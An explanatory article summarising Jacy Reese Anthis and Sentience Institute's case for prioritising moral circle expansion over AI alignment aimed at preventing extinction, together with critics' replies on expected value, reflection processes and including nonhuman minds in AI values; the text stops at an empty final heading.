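# Jacy Reese Anthis and Sentience Institute on moral circle expansion versus AI alignment

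## The choice between widening moral concern and aligning AI

Moral circle expansion and AI alignment are two strategies for improving the far future. Moral circle expansion means increasing human concern for sentient beings (those that can have good or bad experiences) who now receive little, such as farmed animals today and perhaps some computer programs later. AI alignment means making it more likely that an advanced AI behaves as its designers want. In February 2018, Jacy Reese Anthis, co-founder of the think tank Sentience Institute, compared the two in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He tentatively concluded that people who want to improve the far future should prioritize moral circle expansion over reducing extinction risk through AI alignment. His main reasons were that the far future does not look very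 good in expectation and that few people work on widening moral concern. He thought the best counterargument was that technical research might be easier than social change.

Anthis was writing for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that the long-run future holds vast moral value and that people today ought to help it go well. Those who acted on this view had typically tried to prevent human extinction, and Anthis thought AI alignment was probably their favourite way to do that. He agreed that the far future is important but disagreed with them about how to improve it.

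### Anthis and Sentience Institute

Anthis came to the subject from animal advocacy. In a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Thinking Through "Digital Minds" w/ Jacy Reese-Anthis*, he recalled that he began volunteering around 2013 for Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses how effective animal charities are. According to Sentience Institute's staff biographies, he later worked there as a researcher and chaired its board, then became a senior fellow at Sentience Politics. He also wrote *The End of Animal Farming* (2018), about how scientists, entrepreneurs and activists are building a food system without animals.

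Sentience Politics, a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, split in two in 2017. One part kept the name and ran political initiatives in the German-speaking countries. The other became Sentience Institute, with Kelly Witwicki as executive director and Anthis, then writing as Jacy Reese, as research director. The foundation provided a seed grant of $60,000, which it confirmed in *Update on the future of Sentience Politics*.

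In their launch announcement for Sentience Institute, the two founders said they wanted a society that fully considers the interests of all sentient beings, whatever their species or "substrate" (the material a mind runs on, whether neurons or silicon). They narrowed the work to farmed animals because, they said, the full mission was too large to start on all at once and farmed animal advocates already wanted research on strategy. They planned randomised trials and case studies of past social movements, including British antislavery. Asked in the comments why they had chosen this niche, they answered that moral circle expansion fell between animal advocacy and far-future work and so had been "kind of homeless". They expected that the focus on farming might change within a few years but that the commitment to moral circle expansion would last. A reply under the 2018 post gives another reason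 for starting with farmed animals, that advocacy for digital sentience would probably have been hard to fund.

Sentience Institute's focus did shift towards digital minds. In 2021 Anthis and the philosopher Eze Paez published the paper that Anthis (2021), in *Moral Circle Expansion*, called foundational to the institute's research. It was already concerned with a potentially astronomical number of future beings. A year later Sentience Institute (2022) said its main focus was surveys and behavioural experiments meant to build a field of research on digital minds. By June 2023, when the staff last revised Sentience Institute's *Our Perspective*, most of the current work was on digital minds. In *2025 End of Year Summary*, Pauketat (2026) reported on the year's articles drawn from the institute's survey on AI, morality and sentience. Anthis has moved in the same direction. In his *Curriculum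 Vitae* (2025) he lists a visiting post in computer science at Stanford and describes the institute as a "research lab studying digital minds".

In this debate, a digital mind is a mind that runs on artificial hardware and might be sentient. Sentience Institute uses the term somewhat more loosely, since Pauketat also counts systems that only appear to have faculties such as reasoning, emotion and agency. The institute explains the shift by arguing that digital minds could become extremely numerous, because software is easy to copy, and that many might be so unlike humans that people would overlook their interests, much as they overlook those of most animals.

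### The moral circle

The moral circle is the boundary around the beings whose interests a person or society takes into account. The historian William Lecky introduced the idea in 1869 and the philosopher Peter Singer popularised it in 1981. Sentience Institute draws it as a set of rings. Beings in the inner ring get full consideration, those in the next ring get a moderate amount, those at the frontier get very little, and those outside get none. Full consideration does not mean identical treatment. A hen in the inner ring would not get a vote, because she has no interest in voting, but her interest in avoiding pain would count in full.

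The institute distinguishes a person's attitudinal circle, which is what they think the moral circle should look like, from their behavioural circle, which is how they actually treat others. Someone who tells a pollster that the suffering of hens matters a great deal, but then buys the cheapest eggs in the shop, has hens well inside their attitudinal circle and near the edge of their behavioural circle.

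It also separates the personal circle from the societal one. A vegan may include pigs in her personal circle while her country farms them by the million. The institute is mainly interested in the societal circle, meaning the laws, policies and norms that protect the interests of different beings. The two distinctions are independent, so one can ask both how a society treats pigs and how its members think it should treat them. This matters for evidence because surveys measure attitudes most directly, while the welfare of a pig or a digital mind depends on what the society around it does.

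The word "circle" also oversimplifies the actual pattern of concern. The institute gives the example of the bald eagle, which Americans treat with special care as their national symbol, although birds in general are at the edge of the American moral circle or outside it. By the institute's account, errors on industrial slaughter lines lead to nearly a million birds being boiled alive every year. Sentience doesn't explain this difference in treatment. People also grant or withhold concern according to where and when a being lives, its species, its substrate, and whether its suffering results from an act or an omission. The institute regards all of these factors as irrelevant in themselves, though it allows that considering some of them might be useful if doing so helped sentient beings.

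Anthis uses "moral circle expansion" to mean a strategy for changing the far future. He classes it as one kind of "values spreading", which is any effort to improve the values and behaviour of humanity and its descendants. A campaign for cage-free eggs counts as moral circle expansion to the extent that it makes later generations more likely to care about beings they could otherwise ignore. The benefit to hens now alive is welcome, but it is not part of the comparison with AI alignment.

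### Alignment and extinction

Anthis defined AI alignment narrowly, as increasing the likelihood that humanity creates an artificial general intelligence (an AI that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks people can) that behaves as its designers want. This definition does not require the designers' aims to be good. He used "AI safety" for all work that makes beneficial outcomes from AI more likely. Moral circle expansion could count as AI safety, since designers with wider moral concern might build an AI with better values. But he did not think it was a plausible way to get an AI to follow its designers' intentions, so he treated moral circle expansion and AI alignment as fairly distinct causes.

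Other writers use "alignment" more broadly, to cover choosing good values as well as obeying the designers. Anthis later came closer to this usage in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), where he describes "outer alignment" as the problem of matching an AI's objective to the right values. The two causes have also become harder to separate because, by 2023, Sentience Institute was suggesting that aligning AIs with human interests might be very difficult if humans left AIs out of the moral circle, or if humans and AIs came into open conflict. Below, "alignment" keeps the narrow meaning of the 2018 post.

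Under that definition, aligning AI is different from preventing extinction. In the textbook example, an AI tries to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe because its designers made a mistake. This AI is unaligned and may well kill everyone. But it might also create sentient beings to make the paperclips, and the future would then contain a great many beings who can suffer, possibly with no humans among them.

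Now suppose that the designers succeed, and that they are indifferent to animals. They ask their AI for cheap and plentiful food, and it runs vast farms exactly as they would wish, giving the animals no more thought than they do. Humanity survives and the AI is aligned, yet the animals are no better off and may be far more numerous. Anthis called this prospect "especially concerning": an AI that cares about nonhuman beings only to the extent that humans do might not be enough to make the future good on balance. (There is an odder possibility too. Designers who thought even the best achievable civilisation worse than nonexistence could build an aligned AI that brought about extinction on purpose.)

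Anthis recognized that his comparison risked conflating the two ideas. He noted that most effective altruists working on alignment took the main danger to be something close to extinction, and he largely followed them for readability. He called this an important qualification for the whole post. The simplification weakens the comparison, because the value of alignment depends a good deal on what an unaligned AI would replace humanity with.

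### Population, quality and the comparison of causes

Behind the argument lies a simple piece of accounting, which Anthis spelled out in 2022. The moral value of the long-term future is a double sum, over every point in time and every individual alive at that time, of the quality of that individual's existence:

V = Σₜ Σᵢ qᵢ,ₜ

Here qᵢ,ₜ is the value of individual i's existence at time t, which can be negative. A population risk is a risk to the number of individuals the sum will include, with extinction as the extreme case. A quality risk is a risk to the size or sign of the q terms. If a thousand individuals each have lives worth 2 units, the total is 2,000. Halving either the population or the value of each life reduces the total to 1,000, and extinction reduces it to zero. If the value of every life instead falls to −1, the total is −1,000, and each additional life of that value lowers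 it further.

The sum assumes that creating a good life adds value in the way that improving an existing life does. Anthis accepts this assumption, though many philosophers dispute it. Effective altruists use the term "s-risks" for quality risks that involve suffering on an astronomical scale.

Because the future is uncertain, longtermists compare expected values, which average the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A small chance of a very bad future can greatly lower the expected value. Such calculations are mostly infeasible over long periods, as Sentience Institute admits, so effective altruists use a rougher test with three parts. Scale, which Anthis also calls importance, is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is how much progress extra effort would produce. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives, on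 the theory that the easiest opportunities remain when few people have looked for them.

The results depend on how broadly each cause is defined. Anthis points out that defining a cause more broadly increases its scale but tends to make it less tractable. Neglectedness can also be misleading, because a newcomer may achieve less in a nearly empty field than in a busier one. The problem of definition is especially serious for moral circle expansion, which can be defined to include little more than Sentience Institute or the whole animal movement.

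Timing matters because of the possibility of value lock-in, in which a society's or an AI's values become very hard to change. Later generations can otherwise correct earlier exclusions from the moral circle, as abolitionists did with slavery, but after lock-in the moral circle of the time may be permanent. Anthis names advanced AI, much longer human lifespans and high-speed interstellar colonisation as possible causes of lock-in. An AI built to preserve its designers' values would be the most direct route. It would make both moral circle expansion and AI alignment urgent, because the same early decisions could settle how well the AI follows its designers and which beings those designers care about.

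### How the post came about

Anthis wrote in the 2022 essay that until 2014 he had accepted, without much examination, that the future would be good. That year he thought through the evidence and decided to prioritise moral circle expansion. He raised the question on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2016 and set out his position in full in February 2018, after several people had asked him why he did not favour alignment.

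Greg Lewis, who was interested in the topic, gave Sentience Institute $1,000 on condition that the post appear on the Forum. According to Anthis, Lewis decided on the donation before there was a draft, reviewed the text before publication, and did not necessarily agree with any of it. Anthis described the post as largely a collection of existing arguments, with his own views on them "mostly intuitions".

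The post was originally titled *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, and Anthis still cited it that way in 2022. He later lengthened the title for clarity, and it now ends "Over Reducing Extinction Risk Through Artificial Intelligence Alignment". The new title narrows the claim by comparing moral circle expansion with alignment as a means of preventing human extinction, rather than with alignment as a whole. The comparison excludes, for instance, work to stop an unaligned AI from causing astronomical suffering. Anthis found that work interesting but was unsure how tractable it was.

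## Anthis's case for moral circle expansion

The value of preventing human extinction depends on how good the future would be if humanity survived. Anthis thought that effective altruists had mostly assumed it would be very good, and he called this a "tragically unexamined assumption". In 2018 he estimated that the expected value of the far future is close to zero, because the good and bad possibilities roughly cancel out. If so, preventing extinction does little good on average, and altruists may do more good by trying to change what kind of future humanity has.

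### Why the future might not be good

Anthis agreed with the optimists that the moral circle has tended to expand and will probably keep expanding. He thought that the powerful beings of the far future would care about their equivalents of elephants and chimpanzees. But he worried about minds that are easier to overlook, such as a sophisticated program that mines asteroids and can suffer but has no facial expressions. He guessed a 5–30% chance that the moral circle would never include all sentient beings, and added that he was not prepared to justify the figure.

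Beings outside the moral circle would be in danger because the powerful would have uses for them. Anthis lists labour forces for distant colonies, scientific experiments, war games, religion and revenge, among others. In some cases the suffering itself would be useful. Someone might threaten to torture beings that a rival cares about, or punish digital workers because punishment motivates them better than reward, as seems to be true of animals because of how they evolved. Anthis was very unsure whether artificial minds would also respond more strongly to punishment.

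Anthis only partly accepted the objection that technology will make such exploitation obsolete. He did not expect factory farming to last into the far future, because it is an inefficient way to make food. But he doubted that efficiency would eliminate every use of sentient beings, partly because people seem to get more satisfaction from power over other minds than over barren landscapes.

He also thought that suffering may take less energy to produce than happiness. Effective altruists use the word "hedonium" for matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, and "dolorium" for the equivalent with suffering. Anthis thought that future people were more likely to make hedonium than dolorium, but that 100 joules' worth of dolorium would be far worse than 100 joules' worth of hedonium would be good. His indirect evidence was that wild animals seem to suffer much more than they enjoy,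 and that it is generally easier to destroy things than to create them.

The case for a value near zero depends heavily on this last claim, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that there are only two possible futures. In one the moral circle reaches everyone and the future is worth +1. In the other it does not, and the future is worth −k. If the bad future has probability p, the expected value is

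(1 − p) − pk

This is zero when k = (1 − p)/p. At a probability of 30%, the bad future has to be about 2.3 times as bad as the good one is good. At 5%, it has to be 19 times as bad. If the two futures are equally far from zero, the 5–30% guess gives a positive expected value, between +0.4 and +0.9. The simplification also favors Anthis's case, since the future might still be good overall if the moral circle left out a few kinds of mind.

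### Keeping options open

80,000 Hours, which gives advice on high-impact careers, had argued that people who are unsure whether the future will be good might still want humanity to survive, so that later and wiser generations can decide what to do. Anthis thought this argument was circular. Survival keeps bad options open as well as good ones, so it is valuable only if future people will work out what is best, choose it and manage to carry it out, which pessimists doubt. He allowed an exception for people who expect the danger of extinction to pass within a few years, since they and their colleagues might still be around to make the decisions.

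He added that survival can also close off options. A civilisation that has spread between the stars may have no "off switch", and Anthis wrote in 2022 that nobody could reduce extinction risk in the 2020s and then easily raise it again in the 2030s if research showed that to be wise. He conceded that there are many more kinds of surviving civilisation than of extinct ones.

The charge of circularity is a little too strong. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, so its expected value is zero. If people in a fifth of the bad futures see what is happening and stop it, bringing the value of those futures to zero, the expected value rises to +0.1. The argument therefore needs people in some bad futures to be willing and able to stop what is happening, but it doesn't need to assume that the future is good on average.

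There may be few of these. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, are much more optimistic than Anthis but also think option value is small. People decent enough to call off space colonisation on moral grounds would probably have colonised space fairly humanely anyway. The worst futures are those controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not call it off. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to +0.9, the option value was only 0.07.

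### The scale comparison

Suppose the best possible future is worth +V, extinction 0 and the worst possible future −V. Work on the quality of the future could at most turn the worst future into the best, a gain of 2V. Preventing extinction could at most replace extinction with the best future, a gain of V, so quality work has twice the scale on this measure. If the worst future is instead worth −10V, quality work could gain up to 11V, which is 11 times the most that preventing extinction could gain.

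Anthis gave the comparison little weight because a twofold difference is small when causes often differ by factors of ten or a thousand, and because the result depends on arbitrary choices about what to compare. If an unaligned AI filled the universe with suffering workers, as in the paperclip example, aligning it could change the outcome from −V to +V, the same 2V span as quality work.

His first reason is in tension with his own view that suffering can be much more intense than happiness, which suggests a ratio well above two. His second reason is more convincing. A simpler reason for caution is that these spans only describe the most a cause could achieve, not how much an extra million dollars would change the future.

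Anthis also asked how many possible futures each kind of work could affect. Moral circle expansion would matter if nobody ever built advanced AI, or if AI developed slowly enough for safety to be easy. It would matter less if a programming error produced an AI with no trace of human values, or if the AI's designers ignored current moral views. He guessed that moral circle expansion was relevant in somewhat more cases than alignment.

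### Aligned AI and total suffering

A near-zero expected value counts against alignment only to the extent that unaligned AI would lead to something like extinction. Otherwise, the question is whether aligned or unaligned AI would produce the worse civilisation.

In 2018 Anthis cited an analysis by Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, as weak evidence that aligned AI would lead to more suffering in expectation. Tomasik was more reserved in the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), where he left the question for further exploration. By 2022 Anthis thought the comparison "remains extremely unclear".

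People who control an AI might use it to spread wildlife to other planets or simulate it in detail, and an AI with no interest in anything humans value would have less reason to do either. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that a misaligned AI might create many digital minds as tools and care nothing for their welfare. They think a future shaped by human values would be better according to nearly all moral views.

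Anthis counts happiness as well as suffering, so Tomasik's comparison of suffering under aligned and unaligned AI would not settle which future is better, even if its answer were firm. An aligned AI could cause more suffering than an unaligned one but also create enough extra happiness to make the future better overall.

### Tractability

Anthis gave alignment a small advantage here because he guessed that technical research tends to be easier than social change. He also mentioned some evidence against this guess, though he did not claim that it showed much. Silicon Valley spends heavily on research that often produces little, while small groups with little money helped organise revolutions in Egypt, Serbia and Turkey.

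Alignment also had the better track record. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, had published a well-received paper on how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Sentience Institute had nearly finished four projects, including its antislavery case study and another on nuclear power. Anthis attributed most of the difference to alignment's greater resources. Neither record is much evidence about the far future, since a theorem may have no bearing on the AI that people eventually build, and a case study may not help anyone change a society's values.

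Both kinds of work can backfire. Alignment research may advance AI capabilities in general and so hasten unaligned AI, while a confrontational protest may put people off animal rights. Once solved, alignment might stay solved, whereas a society can abandon its moral gains. Anthis thought this was a weak argument for alignment work because advanced AI might well lock in values too.

In 2022 Anthis no longer gave either side an advantage, although he was comparing the broader categories of quality risks and population risks. He also argued that a reform can have long-term effects even if the reform itself does not last. For example, a peace treaty that collapses within a decade may still do good if it inspires other treaties. It fails in the long run only if it provokes a backlash that cancels the gain.

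### Neglectedness

Anthis relied more on neglectedness, but how neglected each cause looks depends largely on how it is defined. If one counts only organisations explicitly committed to each cause, Sentience Institute was the only one he knew of in effective altruism working on moral circle expansion in 2018, while alignment had several, including parts of DeepMind and OpenAI.

The gap disappears if one instead counts the work that each cause's supporters rate most highly. Anthis put the combined 2016 budget of Animal Charity Evaluators and its top-recommended charities at around $7.5 million. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that all alignment work that year had a budget of around $6.6 million. Moral circle expansion therefore had slightly more money, even without mainstream groups such as People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals. Adding those groups might make alignment the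 more neglected cause, though Anthis noted that alignment budgets seemed to be growing faster.

These budgets are a decade old and can't show which field is more neglected in 2026. Anthis's 2022 essay called neglectedness the clearest difference between quality and population risks because far more longtermists work explicitly on population risks, but it gave no spending figures. Confirming that the claim still holds would require current budgets for both fields, counted by the same rule. The 2016 figures show that even then the claim did not hold under every reasonable definition.

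Anthis also argued that, whatever the current budgets, people have selfish reasons to want AI that does what they ask, while few have selfish reasons to want better treatment for chickens or digital minds. He considered this particularly important because it implies the imbalance will continue. He also thought a careful newcomer could easily outperform the average advocate, since activists had done little good research on what works. But he admitted that, because the field was neglected, someone who wanted to study moral circle expansion had no obvious career path, whereas a talented AI researcher could find a job in alignment fairly easily.

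### Bias

Because much of the comparison rests on intuition, Anthis listed traits that might bias people towards either cause. Eating meat, loving science fiction, preferring mathematics to social projects and being generally happy might favour alignment. Being vegan, having friends in animal advocacy and having suffered a great deal might favour moral circle expansion. He believed that the biases towards alignment were stronger among effective altruists, and said that he had changed his own mind after considering his prejudice against other species and his wish to agree with his friends. One commenter asked how he defined a bias and what reference point he used to identify one. The objection is fair, because we cannot tell from the lists whether someone who has suffered a great deal exaggerates the danger of a terrible future or understands it better than most people do.

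### What changed in 2021 and 2022

Anthis and Paez dropped the direct comparison with alignment in their 2021 paper. They argued from two premises, that all sentient beings matter at least to some extent and that humans currently consider the interests of only some of them. The argument does not require utilitarianism and is compatible with the view that some beings matter more than others.

They also addressed the risk of expanding the circle too far, since a community that shares limited resources with beings who do not matter may wrong those who do. They answered that history contains far more cases of wrongful exclusion than of wrongful inclusion. They also gave some evidence that concern for one group spreads to others. Prominent antislavery campaigners such as William Wilberforce helped to found animal protection societies, and prejudice against other species tends to go with prejudice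 against other humans. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that winning concern for one group causes concern for the next. They also acknowledged that the behavioural circle has clearly narrowed if one counts the animals on factory farms.

In the paper, Anthis and Paez presented a thought experiment about the future. You can create a new world with a 99% chance that every life is better than any human life has ever been, and a 1% chance that every life is worse than the worst. If the two outcomes are equally far from zero, the expected value is +0.98 and you should create the world. On expected value alone, refusing makes sense only if the bad outcome is more than 99 times as bad as the good one is good. Anthis and Paez thought that many people would refuse once they had vividly imagined the bad outcome. They argued that even people who disagree should be somewhat less optimistic,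 since they might be wrong about how much suffering matters. In the 2022 essay, however, Anthis wrote that he was not persuaded by arguments from moral uncertainty and did not account for it.

The 2021 paper is also more favorable to technical work. Anthis and Paez called research on preventing AI-caused suffering a promising approach, although Anthis had left it out of the 2018 comparison. By 2022 Anthis was recommending some forms of AI safety alongside moral circle expansion as ways to improve the quality of the future, and arguing mainly against the focus on extinction.

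The 2022 essay sets out 23 arguments about the value of human expansion into space. Six support a positive value, six support a negative one, and eleven could go either way. Anthis scored each argument for its weight as evidence, and the scores add up to −7. He also tried using the scores as exponents of two, so that a score of 10 counts as 1,024, and got −410. The second method lets a few strong arguments dominate. For example, eight arguments scored +1 cancel one scored −8 under simple addition, but under the second method they add 16 while it subtracts 256.

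Anthis combined his own scores and other people's in various ways, and the result was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. These percentages are how often different methods gave each result, not probabilities of good and bad futures, and they depend on which methods and whose scores he included. A commenter who changed several weights got a fairly optimistic total. In reply, Anthis acknowledged that the sign could easily flip, and gave this as one reason for concluding only that the expected value is "not highly positive".

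That conclusion is weaker than it may sound, but it is enough for Anthis's argument. He thinks that preventing extinction must be weighed against other promising work, so a slightly positive value would not justify prioritizing it.

### The case for a good future

The most detailed opposing case came from Brauner and Grosse-Holz later in 2018. They first imagined today's world spread across space and found that whether its total welfare was positive depended on how one weighs animals. The total is positive if each being is weighted by its number of neurons, because happy humans then outweigh suffering wild animals, but it is negative if one uses the square root of that number, because small animals then count for more.

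Their main argument is about what future people will want. Few people want suffering for its own sake, and the range of possible preferences is so large that future agents are unlikely to want exactly the opposite of what people today would want after reflection. Future agents may well be indifferent to some beings, which could cause great harm, but only as a side effect. Minds created as workers are designed to do their work, while minds created to be happy can be designed for happiness alone, so a given amount of energy would produce much more happiness in the happy minds than suffering in the workers. Even if only a minority cared enough to create happy minds, the happiness could outweigh all the accidental suffering.

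This argument is a serious challenge to Anthis because it implies that the future will be good even if many beings remain outside the moral circle. But it holds only if some people devote large resources to creating happiness and few devote them to creating suffering as a threat. Anthis objected in 2022 that Brauner and Grosse-Holz had left out many relevant arguments.

Anthis also pointed to a 2021 rebuttal by Anthony DiGiovanni. Part of it defends the view that no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently intense suffering. On that view, it doesn't matter if deliberate happiness exceeds accidental suffering. But DiGiovanni grants that preventing extinction is probably good for utilitarians who care only about happiness and suffering and do not give suffering much extra weight. That concession is awkward for Anthis, who gives equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering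 and thinks that creating happy beings adds value.

DiGiovanni's other argument helps Anthis more. Many longtermists believe that a valuable future needs a mixture of things, such as freedom, knowledge and real relationships as well as pleasure. Pain alone is enough to make a future terrible, so if they are right, good futures are harder to produce than bad ones, even for people trying to produce them. People who think simple pleasure is enough have no reason to accept this, and for them the argument from deliberately created happiness keeps much of its force.

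The two sides also disagree about what would follow extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that aliens, or another species that evolves on Earth, might colonise space in humanity's place and do it worse, which would give even pessimists a reason to want humanity to survive. DiGiovanni replies that if others would colonise space with probability p, and the result would be x times as bad as human colonisation, a pessimist should want humans to survive only if x is greater than 1/p. Nobody has good evidence about either number, but if p were 50%, colonisation by others would have to be more than twice as bad.

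## The case for putting alignment first

Greg Lewis, whose donation had prompted Anthis's post, was not persuaded by it. He agreed that an AI would probably turn out better if its designers were less prejudiced against other species. But he thought moral circle expansion would rarely make the difference between a good future and a terrible one. He also thought that the animal advocacy favoured by effective altruists was badly suited to influencing AI.

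### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Lewis worked backwards from the AI dystopias that Anthis feared and asked how often wider moral concern among the designers would have prevented them. Designers who care nothing for animals might still build an AI that learns values well enough to avoid copying their mistake. Designers with a very wide moral circle might still be selfish, reason badly about population ethics, make a technical error, or cut corners because a rival is close behind. Lewis thought that ranking moral circle expansion as highly as AI safety required a doctrine of "AI immaculate conception", which holds that only people free from moral error can build an AI that avoids it.

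Narrow alignment is not sufficient either, because the designers may be indifferent, as Anthis worries. But it comes closer to being necessary, because the designers' moral circle hardly matters if the AI ignores their wishes. The strength of Lewis's argument is therefore that wider concern can help only if three conditions hold: alignment succeeds, nothing else goes badly wrong, and the AI would otherwise have kept its designers' narrow circle.

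Anthis replied that these considerations made sense and that he had little to add to the post. Lewis did not address the possibility that nobody builds advanced AI or that it arrives slowly, which Anthis had counted in favour of moral circle expansion.

### Farms or AI companies

Lewis argued that the best campaigns for preventing AI dystopias should look quite different from those that help the most animals today. Work on global poverty and climate change also widens moral concern. Campaigns for pets help relatively few animals, but they might be a good way to teach people to care about animals in general. And if the attitudes of AI designers are what matter, starting a petting zoo at DeepMind might do more good than abolishing factory farming. Lewis would have welcomed a move by Sentience Institute away from mainstream animal advocacy, but he would still have given moral circle expansion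 a lower priority than AI safety.

Anthis preferred farmed animal advocacy to these alternatives because it was far more neglected and because factory farming resembles the futures he feared, with vast numbers of sentient beings whom most of society ignores. He was not very worried about a future full of suffering AI companions that resemble cats and dogs, and he noted that environmentalists often defend things that are not sentient. He also saw a chance to gain traction in 2018, when many people were excited about growing meat without slaughter. He thought the petting zoo was adversarial and likely to cause a backlash, and he doubted that anyone could move AI researchers very far from the views of the people around them.

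A commenter pointed out that wild animals are even more numerous and neglected than farmed ones, so the same reasons seemed to favour working on their behalf. Anthis answered that he expected most suffering in the far future to come from what people do and relatively little from nature. He added that someone who wanted a very neglected cause would do better to choose digital sentience. This answer weakens his case for farmed animals, because digital minds were the better cause by his own criteria. He held back from that cause because it was difficult to attract money and attention to it.

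He had already conceded part of Lewis's point in a footnote to the post, which Sentience Institute also published on its website. There he considered the argument that alignment has more leverage because it targets one narrow, important factor, the development of advanced AI, and found it "fairly compelling". He inferred that advocates should look for similarly narrow targets, such as widening the moral concern of the people who make the key decisions about AI, whether or not the general public's concern widens too. He also thought they should do more to advocate for digital sentience and to persuade other effective altruists. The institute's later shift to digital minds fits this advice, although its main work has been research.

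The right audience for moral circle expansion depends on where an AI gets its values. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that AI should satisfy human preferences, so animals would count to the extent that humans care about them. Such an AI would draw on everyone's preferences, so a campaign that reached only its engineers would change little. If a company writes the values itself, persuading a few of its employees could matter more than persuading millions of consumers.

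### Would reflection widen the circle anyway?

Lewis's hope that prejudiced designers might build an unprejudiced AI depends on a reflection process, a procedure for working out what people would value after more thought and knowledge. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. The AI would work out what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and it would act on the wishes they would then share. If people would then care about all sentient beings, the AI would act on that concern, whatever its designers think today.

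One commenter argued that advocacy matters only if three things are all true:

1. The AI's creators could be persuaded to widen their moral circle.
2. They do not wish to be persuaded.
3. The AI respects that wish and leaves their moral circle as it is.

This combination is easy to imagine in religion, since a believer might want to keep believing the Bible even if some argument would change their mind. The commenter thought people were much less likely to feel this way about the size of their moral circle.

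Anthis replied that his argument holds if, without advocacy, the creators would fail to give the AI values that lead to a very wide moral circle, including insects and small or strange digital minds, even if they would not object to being persuaded. He thought that most of them, if asked, would deny being wrong about which beings matter. He also doubted that reflection would reliably correct them, because its results may depend heavily on the values people start with.

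Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had argued that humanity would probably reach good values through reflection. Anthis noted in the post that Christiano had not specifically discussed concern for all sentient beings, and that reflection might be less likely to lead to such concern than to values that help people cooperate. That seems right, since an insect or a simple program has little to offer in return for kindness.

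There is little direct evidence about where long reflection leads. Tomasik offered his disagreement with Yudkowsky as an example. They seem to share a view of what consciousness is, and both have thought about it in depth, yet they hold almost opposite views about how many kinds of beings matter morally. Two people are weak evidence, but one would expect these two to agree if reflection reliably produced agreement. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* (2026) similarly notes that many highly intelligent people believe deeply in fairness and compassion and still give animals almost no moral weight, so it recommends against leaving AIs to work out for themselves that animals count.

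### Including every sentient being

Another commenter thought a reflection process has a serious bug if it fails to produce a wide moral circle. On this view, people could work on fixing the process instead of, or alongside, changing everyone's values beforehand. Anthis agreed with a reply that this involves an unavoidable trade-off, because the more firmly designers build in a wide circle, the more likely some people are to find the result alien to their own values.

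The philosopher Adrià Moret works out such a repair in detail in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*. Designers cannot leave the AI to decide whose wishes go into the process. Coherent extrapolated volition includes only existing humans, which Moret compares to including only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Men might well decide, after ideal reflection, to give women's interests equal weight, but that would not justify leaving women out. Moret thinks nonhumans would be in more danger than excluded humans, because people care most about those who resemble them. Factory farming is another sign of this danger.

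Moret's alternative, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, includes every present or future being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. The AI would build a detailed model of each mind and use it to estimate what that being would want with more knowledge and better reasoning, without altering the being itself. It would act on the extrapolated wishes of the beings that exist at the time, adding new beings as they come into existence.

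Under Moret's rule, the beings who already exist have to want new minds before the AI creates them. If the AI instead tried to satisfy everyone it expected to exist after it acted, it could do so by creating enormous numbers of minds with simple wishes, whose preferences would outweigh everyone else's. Humans might still want a simulation that turned out to be full of suffering, but the minds inside it would count as soon as they existed, and Moret thinks the AI would almost certainly stop their suffering.

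A commenter on the 2018 post worried that an AI that gave equal weight to the preferences of all humans and all chickens might neglect the humans, because there are more chickens. Moret answers a related objection, that the AI might adopt the violent wishes of predators, by arguing that their victims' wish not to suffer would count for far more. This is a good reason to expect less extreme suffering, but it is less reassuring about the other things humans value, because the preferences of a much larger nonhuman population might outweigh theirs.

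Moret is also unsure whether anyone should try to build such an AI in practice. An AI that almost had the right goals might create a great many digital minds because it valued them, then fail to notice that they were suffering. An AI indifferent to digital minds would be less likely to make that mistake. Trying to include nonhumans might also provoke a backlash from people who want a human-only process. Advocacy is relevant here too, because somebody has to persuade the people in charge to include other beings, which will be easier if those people already care about them.

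### Gains from trade

Even a minority that cares about digital minds might be able to protect them. One critic of Anthis argued that technology will make it easier for people with different values to strike deals, so it may not matter much whether 10% or 100% of future people have a wide moral circle.

Suppose 100 people own equal shares of a future economy, and ten of them care about digital minds. The other ninety use software that suffers. Switching to software that cannot suffer would cost each of them 1% of their share, or 0.9 of a share in total. The ten could cover this by giving up 9% of what they own, and all the digital suffering would end.

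Tomasik replied that 10% and 100% support could still lead to substantially different policies, depending on how passionate the minority is and how much it costs to satisfy them. He said the same about 1% and 10% support for more unusual beings. In the example, if switching costs each of the ninety 20% of a share, they lose 18 shares in total, which is more than the ten own. If switching costs 1% but only one person cares, that person would have to give up 99% of their share to compensate the others. Paying people to prevent suffering also gives others a reason to threaten to cause it. Trade is therefore a strong objection where protection costs little and many people want it, but a weaker one for the small, strange minds that Anthis worries about most.

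The critic also argued that advanced AI will be very difficult to control, so any group that manages it will probably have had to think carefully about values and cooperation, and is unlikely to impose its first guess about morality on everyone else. Tomasik doubted that careful thought makes people's moral views converge, since people who study philosophy tend to move further from common moral assumptions. The critic conceded that moral circle expansion could make a difference if narrow values were technically easier to build into an AI, or if controlling AI took less foresight than expected.

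### Competing moral movements

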